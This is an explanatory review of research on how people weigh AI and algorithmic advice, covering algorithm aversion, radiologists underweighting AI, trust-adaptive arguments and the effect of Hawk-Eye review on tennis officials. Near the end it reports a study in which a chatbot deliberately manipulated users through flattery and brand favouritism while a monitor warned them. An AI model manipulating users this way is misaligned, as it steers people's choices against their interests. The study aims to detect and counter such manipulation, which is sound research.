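People rejected the model partly because they expected far too much of it. Before any practice, participants in that experiment thought the model would get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who saw its results lowered their estimate to about 15. People who saw their own results also lowered their estimate of themselves, from about 17 states to 8, so they noticed their own mistakes. But their general confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed, while confidence in the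 model fell. People who were equally confident in both usually chose the human, which suggests that beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain the choice.

A 2018 follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could alter its output. Participants forecast how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, after learning that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, only 32 per cent chose the model. The share was 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

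The size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent by up to 5 and 68 per cent by up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely improve a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so people seem to have valued some control more than the accuracy it could add. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

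Tight limits on changes also kept people from making the model's forecasts much less accurate. In an experiment with the airline task, people who could replace ten of the model's forecasts entirely chose the model far more often than people who could not change it, but their final forecasts were no more accurate, partly because some of their changes were large. A manager who wants staff to use a good algorithm might therefore let them make small corrections to every forecast rather than unlimited corrections to some.

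### Preferring an algorithm to a person

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the true weight. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates, and half read that it was those participants' average estimate. The average weight of advice, meaning how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice as a share of the distance, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg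 and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The experiments asked different questions, which accounts for most of the conflict.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Logg and colleagues (2019), weight-guessing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What people had seen of the algorithm's record | 10 or 15 forecasts with results, in the groups that turned against it | Nothing |
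| Alternative to the algorithm | Usually their own forecasts | The same advice with a human label |
| Possible responses | Choose one forecaster for all paid forecasts | Move any distance towards the advice |
| Main result | Seeing errors made people avoid the algorithm | The algorithm label made people follow advice more |

People reject correct AI advice mainly because they have seen AI make errors. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's 2015 experiments, people in the control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the algorithm more often than the human. Readers who cite the experiments as proof of a general dislike of algorithms overlook this result.

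People also tend to overrate their own judgement, so any adviser will look unpopular in an experiment where the alternative is the participant's own judgement. When Logg and colleagues had participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Dietvorst's experiments hint at the same effect, since people were more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model err made people less willing to bet on it even when the alternative was another participant.

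Giving people an all-or-nothing choice may also exaggerate how much they reject a model's advice. In the 2018 follow-up, one group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts. People who could combine the model's forecasts with their own therefore moved much closer to the model, although most others declined to rely on it entirely.

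People can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still give it too little weight. Based on the averages that Logg and colleagues found, someone who first guessed a weight of 140 pounds would have moved to about 150 on an algorithm's advice and 147 on other people's, but the true weight was 164. Experienced professionals who make forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice even less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. In the mammogram experiment, experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but the confidence that comes with experience can also lead experts to dismiss right ones.

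Later work has not established either aversion or appreciation as the general rule. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues found underreliance more common than overreliance, but heavily dependent on context. Results also varied with the task in the older studies that Logg and colleagues describe. People preferred their friends' recommendations for books and jokes to a computer's, but in logic problems they agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an expert system.

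### Radiologists and an AI better than most of them

In the experiments so far, most participants were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not have the history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes.

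Most of the radiologists read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget earlier readings. A further 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI.

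Agarwal and colleagues scored the readings against the averaged opinions of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with experts, who can be wrong themselves, but many chest conditions have no definitive test. The main results were similar when the researchers constructed the standard in several other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, meaning it had an 85 per cent chance of giving a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgement would have scored 0.88.

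The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although the radiologists did use them. Seeing the predictions reduced the distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Clinical history reduced the average error by 4 per cent.

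Agarwal and colleagues attributed the lack of benefit from AI advice to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

Mistrust does not seem to explain why the radiologists gave the AI's advice so little weight. They had read about how the AI performed compared with other radiologists and had seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either. People can apparently think well of an AI and still give its advice too little weight.

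### An example of underweighting

After examining a patient, a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the patient has a particular disease. An AI then flags the disease. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning it is nine times as common in patients who have the disease as in those who don't. For instance, the AI might flag 90 per cent of patients with the disease and 10 per cent of those without it.

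Out of 1,000 such patients, 300 have the disease and the AI flags 270 of them. It also flags 70 of the 700 healthy ones. Of the 340 flagged patients, 270 are sick, so the doctor should now put the chance of disease at about 79 per cent.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. The doctor starts with odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 9 gives 3.86, which is again 79 per cent. To allow for people who give evidence too much or too little weight, Agarwal and colleagues use a formula from the economist David Grether:

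log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Here b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on one's own judgement. Both are 1 for someone who reasons correctly about independent evidence. If b is 0.5, the doctor in effect multiplies the odds by the square root of 9, which is 3. The new odds are 1.29, a probability of about 56 per cent.

Suppose the treatment is worth its risks only when the probability is above 60 per cent. A doctor who gives the AI's advice full weight will treat the patient, but one who gives it half weight will wrongly hold back. The advice has raised the second doctor's estimate from 30 to 56 per cent, yet the decision is the same as it would have been without it. A researcher who recorded only decisions would conclude that this doctor had ignored the AI.

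The radiologists gave the AI even less weight. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. A doctor with those weights would reach only 46 per cent in this example.

The harm from underweighting the AI depends on how likely an abnormality must be before the doctor orders follow-up. From the radiologists' recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that they typically considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed abnormality. A radiologist with those priorities should order follow-up whenever an abnormality is more than one-third likely. At 46 per cent, the doctor would order it anyway, so underweighting the AI would make no difference to this patient.

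### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's predictions sometimes made radiologists perform worse, and giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain this. A person who underweights good, independent evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues show that such a person never does worse with the AI than without it, provided they weigh their own evidence correctly.

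The harm came from the two readings being based partly on the same evidence. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks the abnormality 50 per cent likely, and the AI gives it 40 per cent. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is fairly strong evidence for the abnormality, because it raises the probability from 10 to 40 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 6. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its estimate adds no new evidence, and the radiologist should stay at 50 per cent. If the AI usually gives shadows like this one a much higher probability, its 40 per cent is even a reason to think the abnormality less likely.

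A radiologist who treated the AI's evidence as new and gave it full weight would raise their estimate to 86 per cent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would reach 61 per cent, which is still too high and just above the 60 per cent threshold. In the data, radiologists likewise raised their estimates on average when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

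In about 22 per cent of readings, radiologists who ignored the overlap would have adjusted in the wrong direction, and the AI made their estimates worse. In another 52 per cent, ignoring the overlap made the AI's evidence look stronger than it was, and estimates became slightly worse on average. In the remaining 25 per cent, the AI's evidence was at least as strong as it looked, and estimates improved considerably. Weighted by frequency, the gains were about 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the losses 0.026, so the overall effect was close to zero.

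In the shadow example, the low weight limited the damage from double counting. Persuading radiologists to give the AI more weight might therefore make some of their readings worse, unless they could also recognise when its advice added information they did not already have.

Based on how radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a hospital would do best to leave most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI. That conclusion assumes radiologists would keep making the same errors. They had no feedback on how well they used the AI, and it gave only probabilities, so people might do better with practice or with a system that explains its findings.

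### Trivia teams with two AI teammates

Gor and colleagues observed people using language models in a competition they cared about. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed good advice in 3.9 per cent of 998 opportunities (about 39 times), while bad advice led them to make harmful changes in 1.7 per cent of 666 (about 11 times).

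The two rates are probably closer than they look. The 666 cases seem to include more than 350 in which the team and both AIs gave the right answer, so there was no bad advice to follow. Excluding those cases, bad advice misled teams roughly 4 per cent of the time, about as often as they missed good advice. The teams made more errors of underreliance mainly because they had more opportunities to make them.

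Both rates are far below those in most other experiments, probably because the teams were often unsure of their first answer. In 998 cases, that answer was wrong and an AI could have helped. The teams were unsure in 820 of these cases and missed the right answer in only 1.1 per cent of them, compared with 16.9 per cent when they were confident. A correct trivia answer may also be easier to recognise than a correct reading of an X-ray, because it makes sense of the clues.

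About half of the missed corrections came from 31 cases in which one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams failed to switch to the right answer in 64.5 per cent of these cases. Gor and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But a second opinion that matches one's own is evidence too, so following the majority would often have been reasonable.

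In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without asking the team, and teams could mute an AI they no longer trusted. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Such a quick reaction, which resembles algorithm aversion, was unusual. The researchers estimated that 73 per cent of muting decisions came later than would have been best and only 18 per cent came too early. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. People who see an AI fail do not always give up on it too quickly, especially when its errors lose them points and they can mute it for one task while still using its advice in another.

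### When overriding makes sense

People sometimes know things that the AI does not. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, and the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. A radiologist can check for a cough in the patient's notes, which an AI given only the X-ray does not have.

Such knowledge justifies overriding the AI only if it is strong enough. Suppose the AI puts the probability of pneumonia at 80 per cent (odds of 4), and treatment again makes sense only above 60 per cent (odds of 1.5). The doctor knows that the patient has no cough. If, among patients with X-rays like this one, the absence of a cough is six times as common in those without pneumonia as in those with it, the odds fall to 0.67 and the probability to 40 per cent, so the doctor should overrule the AI. If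 it is only twice as common, the odds fall to 2 and the probability to 67 per cent, and the doctor should still treat. To justify overriding the AI here, the absence of a cough must be more than about 2.7 times (4 ÷ 1.5) as common in those without pneumonia.

The evidence for overruling the AI must also be something the AI has not already assessed. A radiologist who overrules it because the patch looks harmless is relying on the same picture the AI used. Overruling can still be right if the radiologist reads such pictures better than the AI, but most of those in the experiment did not. In Dietvorst's admissions task, participants had the same facts about each student as the model, so they had little basis for overruling it. Many still believed that people were better than the model at spotting underappreciated candidates.

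Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial may have much useful information that an algorithm lacks, because they can hear from the defendant and the lawyers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined how well judges in a US city used their discretion when an algorithm also made recommendations. Such decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they developed statistical methods to deal with this missing information.

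In one study, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. In signal detection terms, those judges had almost no sensitivity to when the algorithm was wrong. They may have misread useful information or given too much weight to details that predict little.

Judges may also have motives other than accuracy. Concern about their image can make people reject advice, but public scrutiny can also make them more likely to follow it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants.

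Angelova and colleagues also report that the remaining 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Banning overrides would probably improve most judges' decisions but worsen this minority's. A court could instead track how each judge's overrides turn out, since a judge who feels sure that a case is exceptional may belong to either group.

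## Can trust be adjusted so that people follow only good advice?

Changing how much people trust an AI could backfire, whether a designer lowers trust because people follow wrong advice or raises it because they ignore right advice. If trust only moves people's criterion for accepting advice, lowering trust will lead them to reject some good advice along with some bad. To follow only good advice, people need to be better at telling whether it is right.

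### Trust and the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured people's trust repeatedly over 30 problems. Participants answered each problem, saw a simulated AI's answer and how confident it was, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

Two groups of 30 laypeople with university degrees answered school science questions with two options each. Without help, people got these questions right 67 per cent of the time. A group of 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, choosing among four conditions. Without help, doctors were right 74 per cent of the time. The AI was right 71 per cent of the time for the doctors and one lay group. For the other lay group, it was right 64 per cent of the time and overstated its confidence.

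When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the trust they had reported after the previous problem predicted whether they would switch, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the group. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. Higher trust therefore went with accepting more of both right and wrong advice, as we would expect if trust mainly shifted people's criterion for accepting advice.

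The correlations make trust look like a better predictor than it is. Srinivasan and Thomason averaged the decisions made at each trust score, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions, and correlated those averages with the scores. They also pooled all participants, so the pattern could arise partly because some people always trust and follow an AI while others never do. The researchers had to change what the AI did to find out whether people can be steered towards better decisions.

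### Arguments for and against the advice

In some groups in their next experiments, the AI gave a three- or four-sentence argument for its answer whenever a person's trust was 4 or lower. In others, it gave one or two reasons its answer might be wrong whenever trust was above 8. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written these arguments in advance for every possible answer, right or wrong.

When trust was low, supporting arguments reduced underreliance by 13 to 31 per cent, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 10 to 19 per cent. When trust was high, counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 per cent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent.

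Srinivasan and Thomason also added the rates of underreliance and overreliance together. Supporting arguments reduced this sum by as much as 38 per cent, more than they reduced underreliance in any task, so overreliance must also have fallen in at least one task. Counterarguments reduced the sum by as much as 36 per cent, so in at least one task people must also have accepted more correct advice. Simply becoming more or less willing to accept advice could not have reduced both errors, so people in those tasks had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, probably because it is easier to argue convincingly for a true answer than for a false one.

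A further experiment used a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on the science questions, with 30 people in each of two groups.

| Trust before the decision | Measure | Advice only | Arguments matched to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high | Sum of the two error rates | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Low or high | Final answers right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

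If sensitivity was about the same at low and high trust, these figures imply that it rose from roughly 0.5 to 0.85. Moving each criterion towards the middle would also have reduced the sum of the errors, but only to about 81 per cent. Part of the improvement may have come from how the system chose its counterarguments. It generated ten lines of reasoning for each question and could offer a counterargument only if at least one of them had reached the other answer, so a counterargument was also a sign that the model's answer was uncertain.

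These comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust, and the arguments may have changed who reported such trust and when. The groups could therefore differ despite random assignment. But in both tasks where the researchers had the AI use both kinds of argument with the same person, this approach also led to the highest accuracy when counting disagreements at all levels of trust.

Giving arguments all the time worked less well. Constant supporting arguments made doctors less accurate, and in one version of the science task they increased underreliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw many misleading arguments stopped believing all arguments.

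They also tested delays without arguments on the science questions. Making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. These people may have become better at telling good advice from bad, or just less willing to accept advice. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds, when it was doing no extra reasoning, had little effect. The arguments added time as well, since people who received a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

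### Estimating trust without asking

Few workers would put up with rating their trust after every decision, so a practical system would have to estimate it. One rule that Srinivasan and Thomason tried updates the estimate after each piece of advice:

new estimate = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old estimate

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest result counts. If r is 0.3 and the estimate starts at 0, two right answers raise it to 0.3 and then 0.51, and a wrong answer after that lowers it to about 0.06.

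This rule and four other methods estimated trust poorly. When the researchers tested them on 30 people whose data they had not used to develop the methods, the estimates correlated with reported trust at between 0.25 and 0.51. The researchers also scored how well each method detected low and high trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means finding most such moments with few false alarms. No method scored above 0.5. A system using these estimates would often give reasons against its own advice to someone who already doubted that advice.

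Predicting compliance directly may be easier. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed three experiments in which a robot gave people a series of recommendations. Whether someone followed the first recommendation helped to predict how often they followed the rest in all three experiments. A standard 12-item questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust was not a useful predictor of compliance in two of them. In the third, people who scored higher on the questionnaire complied less, while those who had followed the first recommendation complied nearly 12 per cent more often afterwards.

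A user's early choices therefore give a system some information without requiring extra effort. But they don't show whether the user complies out of trust, and a high rate of compliance is a problem only if much of the advice is wrong.

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used probe questions to estimate how often each person follows wrong advice, then adapted the AI's assistance to that person. Measuring overreliance requires knowing which advice was wrong. This is usually unknown in real work, so an employer might have to plant test cases. Swaroop and colleagues also found signs that people learn to use an AI differently depending on the assistance they have already had, so an estimate made under one form of assistance may be out of date once the system switches to another. People may also object if they know that a system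 is profiling them.

### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning is much easier to provide than a system that tracks each user. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a warning in four experiments with 131 people. Participants either sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or fake. They did this first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from what they believed was an AI. The advice was usually about 90 per cent accurate, but in the middle of the session its accuracy fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 per cent before recovering.

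All participants were told that the AI performed well but could make errors. Half were also told that human intuition is useful for spotting such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Peters and Scharlau expected this group to do better.

| | Neutral instructions | Sceptical instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 74.1% | 74.4% |
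| Switched to wrong advice | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| Sensitivity to whether advice was right | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Criterion | −0.13 | −0.12 |

We calculated the last two rows from the switching rates. The instructions didn't meaningfully change either quantity. Some switches would have happened without advice, because people don't always give the same answer to an ambiguous image on two different days, but this should affect both groups equally.

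Peters and Scharlau's main analysis, which measured how much each person improved on their unaided performance, was slightly less favourable to the warning. Sceptical participants gained a little less from right advice, and any reduction in the harm from wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. A single warning at the start may be too weak. Peters and Scharlau point to an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer reduced overreliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout.

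Participants noticed when the AI got worse. Their reported trust fell and their distrust rose, and neither recovered when the AI improved again. Yet their performance returned to its earlier level, so they seem to have kept using the advice much as before. People who trusted the AI more gained more when its advice was right and lost more when it was wrong, with both correlations about 0.4. Srinivasan and Thomason found the same pattern among doctors.

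People may follow bad advice even when they trust it less than good advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

### Showing more of the AI's assessment

If warnings are too general, showing people how an AI reached each answer might help them more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the overall advice. Depending on their group, they also saw the two separate assessments, written explanations or both.

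| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

We again calculated sensitivity and criterion from the acceptance rates. Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so "accepted" here includes cases where they would have chosen the AI's answer anyway.

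The fullest display raised the share of right decisions by about five percentage points, which the researchers count as more appropriate reliance. But sensitivity hardly changed. People became more willing to agree with the AI, which helped because the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. With an AI that was right only 40 per cent of the time, the same acceptance rates would have lowered the share of right decisions from 53.4 to 52.2 per cent. All four groups got fewer decisions right than the 75 per cent they would have got by always following the AI.

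The separate assessments affected decisions only when they agreed. People took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not. This choice let the researchers isolate the persuasive effect of agreement, but it also meant that agreement could not help anyone spot an error. If a system's assessments conflicted more often when it was wrong, the same display could help people tell good advice from bad, provided that they paid attention to the conflicts, which people in this experiment largely ignored.

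### Signals that the advice may be wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows how much people can gain when an AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In its experiment, 110 people got advice from AIs that differed in how well their confidence did this. People alone were right about 55 per cent of the time. With an AI that was right 66 per cent of the time but whose confidence carried no information, they reached 67 per cent, about what they would have got by always following it. With an equally accurate AI whose confidence separated right from wrong almost perfectly, they reached 78 per cent, better than either they or the AI did alone. Since the AI's accuracy was the same in both cases, this is good evidence of improved sensitivity. The hard part in practice is building an AI whose confidence reliably drops when it is wrong.

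*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that got such a signal from other AI models. It followed the earlier trial in which planted errors lowered physicians' scores. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

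Physicians who received these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, their scores on those cases were about 15 points higher on average. If the cues also led physicians to reject some sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed cases was larger. We can't tell from the overall score which happened, so we don't know whether sensitivity or the criterion changed.

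The two cues probably worked differently. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so it can make a physician more or less willing to accept advice but can't show which recommendations are wrong. The traffic light can, if it turns red mainly for bad recommendations. Errors may have been easier to catch in the trial than they would be in a hospital, because researchers had inserted them on purpose and the three independent models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. When errors arise naturally, language models often share them, and all three might then rate a wrong diagnosis as correct. The method also requires running three more models on every case, and a wrongly coloured light could lead a physician to reject good advice.

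### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong could also withhold advice in those cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's willingness to accept the advice the AI does give. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions without feedback. Some received AI advice on every decision. Others were told that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and it withheld advice on two of the decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, which served as the test.

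Among the roughly 25 per cent of participants who rated their own financial expertise highest, withholding advice raised later acceptance from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, which could be due to chance. People's belief in their own expertise predicted how they responded, but their actual accuracy did not.

Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7 per cent of the time early on and 41.4 per cent later. Among those who sometimes received no advice, acceptance rose from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent. This second group also found the task less mentally demanding, but that explains only about 2.3 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, and the rest remains unexplained.

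All the advice in this experiment was sound, so no one could overrely on it. The result therefore shows a more lenient criterion among self-rated experts, but not whether their sensitivity changed. The same change would do harm if the advice were bad. The AI also withheld advice at random, so people lost two pieces of good advice and could not infer anything from which pieces were missing. If an AI withheld mostly wrong advice, the remaining advice would be more reliable, and people would not need to be as selective.

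### Making people think first

An older remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) credits them with showing that deciding first reduced overreliance. But people disliked it, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the features that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

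Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need the help most.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 people, who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without help, people followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. A separate program that watched the conversation and warned people at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When people also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0 per cent, which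 was not reliably different from either of the other figures. The experiment measured only how often people followed manipulative recommendations, so it can't show whether the warnings also made them reject good ones.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice probably works mainly by making people apply a stricter criterion for accepting it. This would help explain why people in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed were so reluctant to switch to correct advice. A stricter criterion is useful when the AI is worse than the person, but when the AI is better, it leads people to reject good advice.

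### Using a second person instead of trust

Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by never showing people the AI's advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

They simulated this procedure using decisions people had made without AI advice in the ten data sets. In all ten, it beat giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for people who received the advice themselves. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who received the advice themselves.

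If the second person's choices are treated as accepting or rejecting the AI's answer, their sensitivity is about 0.5, close to the 0.4 for people who received advice. The criterion differs much more, at −0.3 for the second person and 0.6 for people who received advice. The second person is hardly better at telling when the AI is right, but has no earlier answer to defend. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time in these data, so the more lenient criterion led to more correct decisions.

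The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. It also needs people who can do the task reasonably well alone. For the fake hotel reviews, which people could identify only 51.1 per cent of the time, the procedure did worse in three comparisons than showing people the AI's advice with an explanation.

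## Do people decide differently when an AI can overturn their decision?

In most of the experiments so far, people saw the AI's answer before they settled on their own answer. Under AI review, they decide before seeing it, and the AI may then overturn their decision.

People might take less care when an AI can overturn their decisions, because they count on it to catch their mistakes. Or they might instead take more care, because review exposes mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

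Both predictions concern effort. Review can also change which mistakes people make, even if they try exactly as hard as before. Suppose a tennis official thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that a ball landed in. If a wrong "in" call and a wrong "out" call are equally bad, the official should call it out. Now suppose that review makes a wrong "out" call one and a half times as bad as a wrong "in" call. The expected cost of calling the ball out is 0.45 × 1.5, or 0.675, and the expected cost of calling it in is 0.55 × 1, or 0.55, so the official should call it in. In general, the official should call a ball in when the chance that it landed in is greater than

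cost of a wrong "in" call ÷ (cost of a wrong "in" call + cost of a wrong "out" call)

In this example, the official's threshold for saying "in" has dropped from 50 to 40 per cent, but the official sees the ball just as well as before.

### Line calls in tennis

In March 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge officials' calls. Officials still judged by eye whether a ball was in or out, but players could now ask for a review by Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras with an average error of 3.6 mm. A large screen showed the result to the whole stadium, and if it differed from the officials' call, the call changed immediately. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when the review upheld the call. Hawk-Eye is more like a measuring instrument than a chatbot, but it put officials in the position described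 above, where they had to decide first and knew that a machine might publicly correct them.

At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye cameras recorded where balls landed before players could challenge calls. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used these records to judge officials by the same standard with and without review. They compared 109 men's matches at seven tournaments without challenges with 589 matches at 28 tournaments that allowed them. They combined the camera data with records of challenges to work out officials' original calls, including those that Hawk-Eye later reversed.

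Officials called more of the closest balls "in" when their calls could be reviewed. Before review was introduced, they wrongly called "in" about 25 per cent of balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, which is under a third of a ball's width. Under review, this error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of wrongly calling "out" balls that landed in by less than 20 mm fell by 4.1 points. These estimates allow for differences in ball speed, score, round and type of tournament.

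Neither figure is precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 16 points for the first, and from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 4 for the second. Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence of a shift. The change in mistakes just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 25.9.

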